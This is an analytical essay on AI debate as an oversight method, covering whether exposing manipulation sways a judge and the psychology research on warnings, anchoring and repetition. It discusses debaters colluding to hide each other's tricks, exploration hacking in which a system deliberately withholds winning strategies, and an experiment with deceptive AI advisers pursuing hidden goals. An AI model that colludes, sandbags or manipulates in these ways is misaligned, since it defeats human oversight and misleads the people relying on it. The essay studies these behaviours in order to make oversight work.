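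The most awkward economic case comes from Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), which examines why companies don't win customers by exposing each other's hidden charges. In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost Hilton nothing. Competition therefore pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with no extra charges and warns everyone about Hilton's.

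The warning informs guests about Hilton's extra charges but wins Transparent no customers. Guests who understand the charges can stay at Hilton for $80 and avoid the extras, for example by using their own phones, at an inconvenience worth $10. The total of $90 is still less than Transparent's $100, so nobody moves to Transparent. Hilton loses money and its guests benefit. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, and it holds even if advertising is free and every customer understands the message.

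In a debate where the judge must choose one side, any support that Bob loses goes to Alice. A hotel market is not zero-sum in this way, because guests can keep the money that Hilton loses. Debate has the same problem if the judge can choose neither side. A judge who hears that Bob has been manipulating them may stop trusting both debaters, and Alice has then used words to reduce Bob's support without increasing her own.

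The problem also returns in a milder form if both debaters use the same trick. Suppose Alice and Bob both speak with exaggerated confidence, which is equally effective for each, and Alice warns the judge about it. If the judge applies the warning to both of them, Alice loses as much as she gains and is worse off by c. Neither debater will therefore mention the trick, even though the game is still zero-sum. The verdict may not suffer, since the two effects cancel, unless the trick works better for one of the answers.

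Developers can also remove a debater's incentive to expose its opponent by changing the rewards. Kovařík and Carey warn that if both debaters gain when both answers seem good, or both lose when a debate is inconclusive, they have a reason to collaborate on the terms "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Either change could look sensible to someone who wanted a more constructive discussion.

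In the model, the change can be small. In the case where exposure raises Alice's chance of winning from 38% to 44%, suppose it also leaves the judge too confused to decide in one debate out of five. If a confused judge picks a winner at random, Alice wins 45% of the time by speaking up, so she does. If both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused, she wins 35% of the time by speaking up, which is less than the 38% she gets otherwise, so she keeps quiet.

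Irving and colleagues argue that repeated debates do not by themselves give debaters a reason to spare each other, even if they remember earlier debates, because in a zero-sum game any benefit to one comes at the other's expense.

A debater may have goals other than winning, even under zero-sum scoring. Buhl and colleagues describe exploration hacking, in which a system avoids strategies that would earn high rewards to keep training from reinforcing them. It might, for example, withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it. For the same reason, Alice could deliberately lose the debate by staying silent about Bob's trick.

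A debater that deliberately stays silent in this way is passing up a strategy that would score better, so Buhl and colleagues want evidence that trained debaters are not missing large rewards. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is evidence that it was not holding back. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get reliable evidence of this kind, and they call this a major gap in their argument.

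### When one exposed flaw loses the debate

Irving and colleagues give the opponent a further advantage by requiring Alice to show a flaw in only one of Bob's arguments, however many he makes. In competitive debating, speakers lose credit for every argument they fail to answer, which rewards making more arguments than the other side has time for. If AI debate worked that way, Alice would have to follow every branch of the tree of possible arguments, and a short exchange could not stand in for the whole tree.

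Applied to manipulation, the rule amounts to a very large penalty b. The judge only has to recognise the trick and vote accordingly, not recover from it. Exposure would then work much more easily, since people may find it easier to follow an instruction than to stop feeling alarmed.

But judges may not follow the instruction. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that a judge might go on believing Bob's emotionally convincing point after Alice has exposed a weaker one as misleading. Suppose the convincing point takes 1.5 from Alice's log-odds and the weaker one takes 0.5. If the evidence adds 1, her log-odds start at -1, a 27% chance of winning. She then refutes the weaker point completely, which restores the 0.5 but takes away the usual 0.2. She has won under the rule, but if the judge ignores it and goes by what remains, her chance is only 33%.

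The rule also fits some arguments better than others. A single flaw defeats Bob's conclusion if it depends on every one of his points, but the conclusion may survive if he has offered several independent reasons. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. The same requirement might make an emotional appeal easier to challenge. Bob would have to say how much one patient's death should count against a drug, and Alice could dispute the number. Irving and colleagues warn, however, that people often judge probabilistic arguments badly.

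A debater with the right answer can lose under this rule for using one trick. That matters less in training than it would in court, because the developer wants the system to learn to defend good answers without tricks and can tolerate a few wrong verdicts along the way. A wrong verdict would matter more to anyone who relied on the result of that particular debate.

The rule gives Bob a strong motive to deny an exposed trick, since admitting it would lose him the debate. Irving and colleagues consider using a new pair of debaters for each turn, so that the Alice in turn seven has no motive to defend what the Alice in turn two said. The judge would then have to score each turn separately, which may be much harder than judging a whole debate, just as a novice at Go can see who won without knowing which moves were mistakes.

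#### Recursive debate as a reply

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on recursive debate. The debaters break the main claim into subclaims, choose one to dispute, and repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a small one. The judge rules only on that last subclaim, and the ruling decides the debate. If Alice can move the dispute to Bob's weaker point, the judge no longer sees his emotional one.

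In an online discussion of the safety case, someone doubted that superhuman debaters would converge on honesty instead of subtle manipulation. Marie Buhl, its lead author, replied that recursion makes honesty more likely to win than it is in ordinary human debates. A debater can lose because of a single inconsistency or manipulative strategy, she wrote, "rather than being able to bury it among lots of claims". She was "pretty unsure" whether this would work and wanted to see what happened once language models became better at debating.

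Alice's reply answers the 2018 worry when Bob's case depends on the weaker point. If the emotional point alone is enough to support his answer, she has to dispute that point, and the judge then rules on the claim that moves them most. Isolating the claim could help the judge examine it closely, but it could also hurt, because the judge no longer has the rest of Bob's speech to put it in proportion.

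Recursion is even weaker against a trick that depends on how claims relate to each other. Buhl and colleagues describe a debater who uses one term in different senses in different subclaims. Each subclaim is true in its own sense, but the argument as a whole is invalid. A judge who sees only the final subclaim cannot notice the shift. Cross-examination, which lets a debater question the other about earlier statements, would prevent this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it. Buhl and colleagues hope that later methods will combine the two. A misleading frame could work the same way if it consisted of many small, individually defensible choices of wording.

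Some honest arguments are also hard to break into subclaims. A researcher's sense that a project is promising may come from having seen hundreds of projects rather than from steps they could list. In a recursive debate, an honest debater who relied on that kind of judgement could look evasive next to an opponent with a tidy but false derivation.

A person or a model of a person has to rule on the last piece, however the debaters reach it. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, but not systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on the judge's biases or emotions. One of their remedies is to let debaters block the types of claim that people tend to misjudge. Alice would then not have to persuade the judge to disregard such a claim, because the judge would never rule on it. But someone would have to know beforehand which types to block, and that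 is easier for threats and graphic stories than for a choice of words or a confident tone.

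## Whether naming a tactic weakens it

If Alice notices Bob's tactic and tells the judge, her accusation matters only if it shifts the judge's verdict. In the log-odds model, *d* is the share of the tactic's effect that exposure undoes, and *b* is the extra penalty the judge imposes on Bob for trying it. Since at least 1961, psychologists have run experiments in which they warn people about persuasion and measure how much the message still sways them. The results give a rough idea of how large *d* might be.

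Most of these experiments compare people who received a warning with people who did not, which helps show whether Alice gains by pointing out Bob's trick. Few compare an exposed trick with an honest argument for the same answer, which would show whether Bob does worse by using the trick than by arguing honestly.

### How a warning could work

A warning might prompt people to think up objections to the message or make them trust the speaker less. It might also annoy them, since people who feel pushed sometimes resist to prove that they are free to decide. The psychologist Jack Brehm named this reaction "reactance" in the 1960s.

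These reactions would affect a debate differently. If the judge can think of a good objection, it weakens the tactic itself and so raises *d*. If the judge loses trust in Bob, he loses support on every point he makes, including the accurate ones, so this works more like the penalty *b*. Reactance doesn't require the judge to think about the question, and a judge who resents pressure might turn on Alice if she presses her accusation too hard.

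In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), the marketing researchers Friestad and Wright describe how people deal with a persuasion attempt by drawing on what they know about the topic, the persuader, and persuasion in general. Persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about which tactics people use, which psychological processes those tactics exploit, whether they work, whether they are fair, and how to respond. People pick it up over a lifetime of dealing with advertisers, salespeople and one another.

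The central step in the model is a "change of meaning". Suppose Bob describes one patient's death in detail. At first the judge hears the story as a fact about the drug. Once the judge thinks Bob chose it to horrify them, it also becomes evidence about Bob. The judge might then ignore the story, ask for the death rate, or decide that the story is fair and give it full weight. The model therefore doesn't imply that recognising a tactic always weakens it. It also suggests that Alice can supply persuasion knowledge the judge lacks, but the judge still needs some knowledge of the topic to replace the story.

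Eisend and Tarrahi's meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), reports that in most studies persuasion knowledge makes people resist more and think less well of the seller, though the size of the effect varies considerably. A blog post about selling, Rimtailing's *Cruise Through When People Suspect Selling* (2022), summarises their analysis of 171 data sets and reports that persuasion knowledge halves the persuasive effect of advertising. If *d* were 0.5 in a debate, then with the illustrative values used earlier (*m* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.2), Bob would keep using his trick unless the penalty *b* exceeded 0.95, nearly twice the penalty needed to deter him when *d* is 0.8.

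The figure of one half is a shaky guide to debate, partly because it is second-hand. Another problem is how researchers often measure persuasion knowledge, which is with questionnaires. *Persuasion Knowledge Model*, from the marketing reference Agile Brand Guide, lists the belief that the source is trying to manipulate you among the usual items. People who already dislike an advertisement may be quicker to suspect manipulation, so part of the link between suspicion and rejection could come from rejection causing suspicion.

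Research on sponsored content avoids some of this problem, because the experimenter decides who sees the disclosure. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers in which people saw content such as an article or post, with or without a notice that a company had paid for it. The notice lowered the credibility of the content and people's opinion of the brand, and it increased resistance to persuasion. The size of the effect depended partly on when the notice appeared. But readers learn from such a notice that someone is trying to persuade them, and a judge in a debate already knows that.

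### Warnings before the message

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled experiments that warned some people, at most 15 minutes ahead, that they were about to receive a message against their own opinion. The topics included compulsory exams for final-year students, higher bus fares and limits on teenage driving. In 17 studies that measured opinions after the message, people who had been warned ended up 0.38 standard deviations further from the message's position than people who heard the same message without a warning. Sixteen of the 17 results were in that direction.

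The warnings only partly cancelled the message's effect. In seven studies that also had a group who received neither warning nor message, people who received both ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than that group. Adding the two figures suggests that the message alone would have moved people by about 0.59, and that the warning removed roughly two-thirds of this. This estimate is crude because the figures come from different sets of studies and the seven results varied widely. But if *d* were two-thirds, Bob would still be better off using his trick unless the penalty exceeded 0.7.

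The size of the effect depended heavily on how much people thought. In six experiments, warnings had a large effect (0.92) when the topic had immediate consequences for the participants and almost none (0.01) when it mattered less to them. Typically, some students heard that a proposed university policy would apply to them and others that it was years away. Warnings had no significant effect when experimenters distracted people between the warning and the message, for instance with an unrelated task. People who wrote down their thoughts in between resisted somewhat more, but the difference was not significant.

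Wood and Quinn found that it made little difference whether a warning mentioned the intent to persuade, the topic and position of the message, or all of these. This favours counter-arguing over reactance as the explanation, because each kind of warning gave people a reason to start preparing objections. If people were mainly defending their freedom to decide, a warning should work best when it reveals that someone intends to change their mind.

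A judge in an AI debate may not respond as these participants did. Alice can name the particular tactic, which the warnings in these experiments did not do. Her judge may also care little about the question, since a person paid to judge debates about a stranger's medical treatment has less at stake than a student facing an extra exam. And if Bob speaks as soon as Alice finishes, the judge may not have time to think, although a written debate could let the judge pause.

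Counter-arguing also tends to protect whatever people already believe. All the messages in the meta-analysis contradicted the participants' own views, and the warnings led them to come up with support for those views. This helps Alice if the judge already leans towards her correct answer, but if the judge leans towards Bob's, a warning about persuasion could make the judge more resistant to her. A judge with no opinion has no view to defend, so would have to use the warning in some other way.

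Warnings can even make people give in early. In 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before any message arrived, people had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear. The shift was 0.71 when the warning described the speaker as an expert and about zero when it described the speaker as a peer. Wood and Quinn think people changed their minds in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. People seem to have put little thought into the change, which largely disappeared when the experimenters announced that the message had been cancelled. People usually resisted the message once they had heard it, so this is probably a minor danger in a debate. Still, telling a judge that Bob is an extraordinarily persuasive AI may move them towards his position before he speaks.

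### Teaching people to recognise a trick

A warning about a particular tactic is closer to what Alice would say. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught people to tell legitimate appeals to authority in advertisements from illegitimate ones, such as an endorsement by someone who only looks like an expert. The training made advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and those with legitimate authorities more persuasive. It also carried over to new advertisements, and it still had an effect when the researchers tested people later, outside the laboratory.

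In their third experiment, Sagarin and colleagues looked at what made people apply the lesson to themselves, since most people think advertising works on others but not on them. The researchers asked some participants to judge an advertisement with a fake authority. They then pointed out that participants who had found it even somewhat convincing had been fooled. This group resisted illegitimate appeals most strongly. Telling people that they were vulnerable had much less effect.

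Naming a tactic may not weaken it if the judge doesn't believe it is working on them. When Alice says that Bob's confident tone is swaying the judge, the judge can agree that Bob sounds confident and still believe the tone has had no effect. Alice cannot easily show otherwise during the debate. A developer could show judges beforehand that they are susceptible, by giving them practice debates that contain tricks and telling each judge which ones they fell for. This training would prepare judges for known tricks, but self-play may produce new ones.

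Inoculation is a related method, which William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. People first hear that someone will challenge their view, then read a weak version of the challenge with a refutation, and later face the full message. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) pooled 54 tests of the method. Inoculated people resisted the later message 0.43 standard deviations more than people who received no preparation, and 0.22 more than people who had only read arguments for their own view. They resisted arguments that the preparation had never mentioned about as well as those it had refuted, so the method does more than teach people replies to specific arguments.

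More recent trials inoculate people against techniques instead of particular arguments, which suits debate better because nobody can know in advance which arguments Bob will use. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media*, made short videos about techniques such as emotionally manipulative language, false dichotomies and personal attacks. The videos made people better at recognising the techniques in social media posts. In a trial with more than 22,000 YouTube users, showing the videos as advertisements improved recognition by about 5% on average. But a judge who can identify emotional language in a quiz may still vote for the debater who uses it.

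### Labels on AI-written messages

Some proposed rules would require companies to label AI-written text, partly in the hope that readers will be more careful with it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Everyone read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written it, some saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate participants thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

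So the labels failed even though people understood and accepted them, probably because a label identifies the author without pointing to anything wrong with the argument. A reader who learns that an AI wrote a sound argument may reasonably go on believing it. The result therefore counts more against disclosing authorship alone than against exposing manipulation. But it does suggest that Alice would gain little from general remarks about Bob, such as that he is a machine trained to win, which the judge could also say of her.

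### Warnings after the message

Alice usually has to speak after Bob has used his tactic. Wood and Quinn left out experiments that gave the warning after the message, so their figures are little evidence of how well a first rebuttal works. They may apply better to later turns, because if Alice exposes a tactic in Bob's opening speech, her accusation also forewarns the judge about the same tactic in his next one.

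A late warning comes after the judge has taken in the message, so the judge can't prepare objections in advance. But it can be specific, because Alice knows what Bob said. She can quote the sentence, supply the missing number, and ask the judge to look again.

*Poison Parasite Counter* (Cialdini, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2021) studied rebuttals that arrive late and come from a rival. Participants saw an advertisement for an invented political candidate, Walter McKinley, and later a rival's advertisement that disputed his claims and portrayed him as dishonest. They then saw the original advertisement again and rated how likely they would be to vote for McKinley. In one experiment with 602 people, an ordinary reply lowered support for him by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no reply. A reply that placed the objections on a close copy of McKinley's own advertisement lowered it by 0.85.

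The copy worked by reminding people of the objections. In an experiment with 712 people, participants who answered right after reading the rival's reply rated McKinley equally unfavourably whichever version they had seen. Ratings differed only when participants read unrelated material and then saw McKinley's advertisement again before answering. In that case, people who had seen the copy rated him 0.63 standard deviations lower than people who had seen the ordinary reply.

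Cialdini and colleagues also followed 330 people for just over two weeks. By the end, each had seen McKinley's advertisement nine times and a reply at most once, on the third day. The ordinary reply had an effect at first, but by day 16 people who had seen it were no less willing to vote for him than people who had seen no reply. The reply that copied his advertisement still had a clear effect. The researchers also tested real advertisements from the 2018 Democratic primary for governor of Michigan. An opponent's actual reply to Gretchen Whitmer did not significantly reduce people's willingness to vote for her, but two modified versions that reproduced her advertisement alongside the objections did. When participants could direct a ten-cent donation, 90% of those who saw no reply gave it to Whitmer, compared with 75% of those who saw the real reply and about 60% of those who saw a modified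 one.

These experiments support exposure more directly than the research on forewarning does, because the accuser had a stake in the outcome and spoke second. They also suggest that written debates could easily be improved by showing Alice's objection next to the sentence it concerns, so that a judge who rereads Bob's speech sees the objection again. This should matter most in long debates, because a judge who decides immediately after Alice speaks has had no time to forget her objection.

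The tactic was easy to counter, though, because McKinley's advertisement was misleading and the rival could explain how. The replies combined factual objections with an accusation of dishonesty, so nobody can tell from the results how much the accusation contributed by itself. An opponent who could object only to the advertisement's tone might have achieved much less. McKinley also never got to respond to the replies.

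### An AI that warns people about another AI

The experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues is closer to AI debate because the manipulator and the system that exposed it were both language models. The warnings protected people from dishonest advisers but sometimes put them off honest ones.

Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI adviser, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In two of them, which the researchers picked at random, the adviser had a hidden goal. For some participants, a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as a "warden". After each of the adviser's messages, the warden read the conversation so far, without the adviser's private reasoning, and either stayed silent or sent the participant a private note. The researchers told it to step in when it saw clear tactics such as false urgency or guilt, suspicious claims that someone could verify, or pressure that grew after the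 person resisted, but not on speculation alone. Each note rated the risk as medium or high, explained the concern in two or three sentences, and recommended one action. The warden could not block anything, and the adviser never saw the notes.

Without the warden, participants did what the dishonest adviser wanted 65.4% of the time. With it, they did so 30.4% of the time.

| Decision | What the dishonest adviser wanted | Fall in its success with the warden |
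|---|---|---|
| Investment | A worse fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points |
| File access | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points |
| Board pitch | A bold strategy that would probably pay less | 38 points |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points |

The fall in the hiring scenario was not statistically significant. Each participant met only two dishonest advisers, so each scenario had about 60 such conversations, roughly 30 with the warden and 30 without. With so few, a real effect of 19 points could easily fail to reach significance. Manipulation may also be harder to expose in hiring. In the investment scenario, participants could calculate each fund's expected return, and in one conversation the warden advised a participant to stick to those calculations. Two candidates' strengths and weaknesses leave more room for argument, and an adviser who raises doubts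 about one of them may be giving good advice.

The dishonest adviser's log-odds of success fell from 0.64 to -0.83, a drop of nearly 1.5. In the model, this drop equals *dm* + *b*, the repaired effect plus the penalty, but these results don show how much each contributed. Besides exposing tactics, the warden recommended actions. These sometimes amounted to a second opinion on the decision itself, and some participants may have followed the advice without thinking about the manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues had no adviser that argued honestly for the worse option, so it is unclear whether manipulation that the warden exposed still worked better than honest argument would have.

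False alarms lowered honest advisers' results by 8.6 percentage points overall, but they did less harm in the file-access and board-pitch scenarios. When the warden objected to a justified request for access to a folder, participants usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file the adviser needed. In the board pitch, participants with an honest adviser made better choices when the warden was present.

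Whether the warnings do more good than harm depends on how common dishonest advisers are. The warden prevented 35 bad decisions for every 100 conversations with a dishonest adviser and spoiled 8.6 good ones for every 100 with an honest adviser. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warnings help overall when at least one adviser in five is dishonest.

The researchers also ran thousands of conversations in which a weaker language model took the participant's place, across 14 scenarios that included voting and access to classified files. Dishonest advisers succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. The warden also lowered honest advisers' success rate by 14.8 points. By the same calculation, about two in five advisers would have to be dishonest before the warnings did more good than harm. Models are a poor substitute for people here, because they followed the warden's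 advice against dishonest advisers far more closely than the human participants did.

The simulations do help show how capable a system must be to expose manipulation, which matters a great deal for debate. A warden no more capable than the model it was protecting cut the dishonest adviser's success from 34.7% to 13.5%, and a warden as capable as the adviser cut it to 10.8%. Recognising manipulation was apparently much easier than producing it, at least for these tactics. That is encouraging for self-play, where Alice is as capable as Bob.

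In one comparison from the simulations, the dishonest adviser's success rate was 23 points lower when wardens could explain what the adviser was doing than when they could send only a fixed notice that the conversation was risky. This fits the advice that Alice should make a substantiated accusation, but Wachowiak and colleagues have not yet made the same comparison with people. Instructing the model to be alert to manipulation also helped, though several of the wardens did better.

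Together, these results are good evidence that an AI can weaken another AI's manipulation by describing it, even when the AI describing it is weaker and speaks after the manipulation has begun. But the warden's position was much easier than Alice's. It gained nothing if the participant believed it, so it had no reason to make a false accusation and could stay silent when it had nothing to report. Participants had reason to treat it as a neutral adviser, and they rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, whereas Alice's judge knows that she wins if her accusation succeeds.

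The dishonest adviser also did not see the warden's notes, so it could not deny the charge, explain its conduct, or accuse the warden of manipulating the participant. Bob can do all three. He will also have had practice, because his opponent exposes him during self-play, and training rewards the tactics and excuses that still work afterward.

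## Influence that survives being pointed out

A judge can believe Alice's accusation, resent Bob's trick, and still vote the way the trick pushed them. Warnings usually weakened persuasion in the experiments above, but they do little against some influences, because people cannot tell what they would have thought without the influence.

### What a judge needs in order to correct

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what a person needs in order to undo an unwanted influence on their own judgement. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, give four conditions. The person must:

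1. know that the influence has affected them;
2. want to correct for it;
3. know which way it pushed them, and how far;
4. have enough control over their response to adjust it.

*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of a law firm partner who interviews a young African-American lawyer and immediately finds him arrogant and not very bright. She argues against hiring him, then wonders whether his race influenced her. She knows her impression of him but can't see what produced it. Even if she were sure his race had mattered, she would not know what she would otherwise have thought of him.

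A judge in a debate is slightly better off. Alice can tell the judge about Bob's influence, and the judge can usually guess its direction, since Bob's tactics presumably favour his own answer. But Alice does not know how far a tactic has moved this particular judge, and she has a reason to exaggerate its effect.

Testing the judge's susceptibility to repetition beforehand might not help much. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have met it before. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, measured this effect in 166 people twice, about a week apart. The size of a person's effect in the first session hardly predicted its size in the second, probably because the standard measures are too unreliable for individuals. An earlier analysis they cite found that some people trust repeated statements less.

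Judges who don't know the size of an influence may correct too much. In passages quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), Wilson and Brekke review studies that drew people's attention to a bias. In some studies the bias disappeared, in others people corrected too little or not at all, and in others they corrected too much. For example, people who have just been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder, but if they realise that something arbitrary put kindness in their minds, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) also traced the difference between these two reactions to whether people were aware of the earlier influence.

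The psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty explain such results by saying that people correct for a bias according to their own theory of it, which may be wrong about its direction as well as its size. Researchers had tended to assume that correcting means moving a judgement away from whatever influenced it. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty and Wegener (1993) studied the opposite case, in which a comparison makes something seem more different than it is, so correcting means moving the judgement closer to the thing used for comparison.

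In the log-odds model, a judge who overcorrects has a *d* above 1. With the illustrative values used earlier (*e* = 1, *m* = 1.5, *c* = 0.2), a *d* of 1.3 gives Alice a 78% chance of winning after she exposes Bob, compared with 73% if he had argued honestly. Overcorrection therefore deters Bob as a penalty would. But such a judge will also mark down a debater whose vivid story deserved the weight it received.

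### Anchoring

Anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate, affects even experienced professionals. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which trial judges considered a prosecutor's demand before choosing a sentence. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered one for 12 months, though the crime was the same and a computer science student played the prosecutor in both cases.

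Wilson and colleagues tested whether people can resist an anchor when they try. They asked students how many doctors the local phone book listed. Some students first saw an irrelevant number and said whether the count of doctors was higher or lower, which raised their estimates. In one experiment, with 58 students, the researchers offered dinner for two to whoever came closest. The prize did not reduce the effect, although students competing for it believed that the irrelevant number had influenced them less than it influenced others.

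In a larger experiment, 408 students took part, and the irrelevant number was an ID number they had to copy down. The researchers explained anchoring to some of them and asked them not to let it affect their answers. They told some of these students only that a number in their heads could affect their answers, and others that a large number would raise their answers. Some were warned before they saw the number and others afterwards. Every group that had seen the number gave significantly higher estimates than students who had not, and none of the warned groups differed significantly from students who had seen the number without a warning.

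Students who received the warning after answering tried to correct their estimates when given the chance to revise. They lowered their average from 745, but not by enough. Other groups learned that large numbers raise people's estimates before they compared the given figure with the number of doctors. Those groups averaged between 487 and 539, while students who saw no figure averaged 219. The researchers told another group, falsely, that large numbers lower people's estimates. That group averaged 641, so a judge who believes a mistaken account of a bias may correct the wrong way.

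Most students did not think the number had affected them much. On a scale where 5 meant no effect, they rated its influence on themselves at 5.23 and on other people at 5.53. Those who reported no effect on themselves still estimated 365 on average, well above 219.

These experiments probably understate what Alice could do. The number in them had nothing to do with the question, and the researchers excluded students who said they knew a lot about the answer. In an earlier experiment in the same series, an irrelevant number did not sway knowledgeable people. Bob's number will usually come with a reason, which Alice can attack. According to *Magic of Figures*, good arguments against an anchor can reduce its effect, as Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in 2000. Alice would therefore do better to explain why Bob's figure is too high than to tell the judge about anchoring.

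The opponent could also offer a figure of her own. Wilson and colleagues speculate that having two competing numbers in mind weakens the effect of each. But this tactic would also work for a dishonest debater, and the judge might end up between two numbers that are both wrong.

### Repetition

Fluency is the usual explanation for why repetition makes statements more believable. A familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. In their review of earlier work, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) report that the effect of repetition persists when people receive advice from reliable sources and when they can earn money for accuracy.

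Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, told people that repeated statements tend to seem truer and asked them to prevent this effect. In their first experiment, they advised participants to consider whether they had already seen each statement during the session, but this did not significantly reduce the effect. In the second, they added reminders to use the warning and questions to check that participants had understood it. The effect became smaller but did not disappear, and they found no sign that people overcorrected.

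Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, found that a warning works much better if people get it before they read the claims. In one experiment, 282 people read trivia claims, half of them false, and 20 minutes later judged those claims along with new ones. Without a warning, they accepted 48% of the new claims and 78% of the repeated ones. People told just before judging that half the claims were false accepted 80% of the repeated claims. People told both before reading and again before judging accepted 65%. The late warning did not reduce the effect of repetition, but the early one removed more than half of it. In another experiment, an early warning still halved the effect three to six days later.

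The early warning made people more sceptical of everything they had read before, including the true statements, but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A judge who becomes wary of repetition in this way will also doubt an honest debater who has to make the same correct point twice.

Alice usually speaks after Bob has made his claim, so a general warning from her may come too late. A developer could warn judges before every debate. The developer could also stop debaters from repeating claims, so that judges wouldn't have to resist the influence of repetition.

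Other features of a speech can make claims more believable without adding evidence. *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* reports experiments in which people believed unfamiliar statements more when they appeared among blatantly true statements than among blatantly false ones. This held for both new and repeated statements, with or without a warning. Bob could therefore surround a doubtful claim with obvious truths, and Alice would find nothing false in them to correct.

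### Facts that go on working after a correction

People often go on reasoning from a statement after accepting that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. This may limit Alice even in what ought to be her easiest case, where she can show the judge that Bob's statement is untrue.

In *Explicit Warnings Reduce but Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2010), Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang gave 125 students 14 messages about a minibus accident. The fourth message described the passengers as elderly people returning to their nursing home. In the eleventh, four of the five groups read that the passengers were not elderly. After a 15-minute unrelated task, the students answered questions such as why it had been difficult to get the passengers out. The researchers counted how often the answers relied on the passengers being old, for example by mentioning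 frailty.

| What students received | Average references to old age | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06 | |
| Correction only | 4.04 | 20% |
| Correction, and an earlier warning that reporters do not always check facts | 3.36 | 34% |
| Correction, and an earlier explanation of the continued influence effect | 2.12 | 58% |
| Correction that added who the passengers really were (college hockey players) | 2.22 | 56% |

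The correction alone had no statistically significant effect, even among students who remembered it. In a second experiment, 42 students received both the explanation of the effect and the information about the hockey players. They averaged 1.04 references, and 17 still made at least one. The researchers asked some of these students whether they had believed the correction. Those who had believed it relied on the false statement about as often as those who had doubts, although only 17 answered.

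Ecker and colleagues favour the explanation that people build a mental model of an event, and that when a central fact is withdrawn, they would rather fill the gap with a discredited fact than leave it empty. This would explain why naming the real passengers helped. It also fits earlier experiments in which researchers tried wording the correction more clearly, repeating it, explaining how the mistake had arisen, and placing it straight after the false statement, all without success.

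So Alice should replace a false statement as well as refute it. If Bob says that a drug killed a patient who had in fact stopped taking it, she should tell the judge what the patient died of. If nobody knows, Bob's explanation may keep influencing the judge because it is the only one available. Speaking second also matters less here. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found in experiments that correcting people afterwards generally worked better than preparing them in advance, though both helped.

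### Opinions that people write themselves

AI writing assistants can influence people without appearing to argue with them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Most had not noticed that the suggestions were biased.

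The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and told others about it afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in attitudes. The assistant also had a stronger effect than similar suggestions shown as ordinary text, so exposure to the arguments does not fully explain the result. People may find it harder to distrust an opinion they helped to write, since rejecting it means rejecting their own words.

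The warnings were about the assistant in general. Alice could do better by pointing to a particular sentence, as the AI wardens did in the experiment by Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues. Still, the result is a reason not to let judges use an AI assistant to write their notes or explain their verdicts, unless the developer trusts that assistant more than the debaters. It also suggests that in formats where Bob can talk with the judge, he can ask questions that lead the judge to write down a conclusion, rather than stating it himself.

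### Rival frames

Alice gains little by telling the judge that Bob has framed the facts, because she has to frame them too. She can instead offer a different frame. Political scientists have studied how people respond to two frames that emphasise different considerations.

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), objected that most framing experiments let people hear only one side. They asked people, for example, whether to allow an extremist group to hold a public rally. People were more willing to allow it when the question mentioned the importance of free speech, and less willing when it mentioned the risk of violence. When the question mentioned both, people tended to answer in line with their general political principles. On this evidence, an opponent in a debate can largely undo the effect of framing by raising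 the consideration that was left out.

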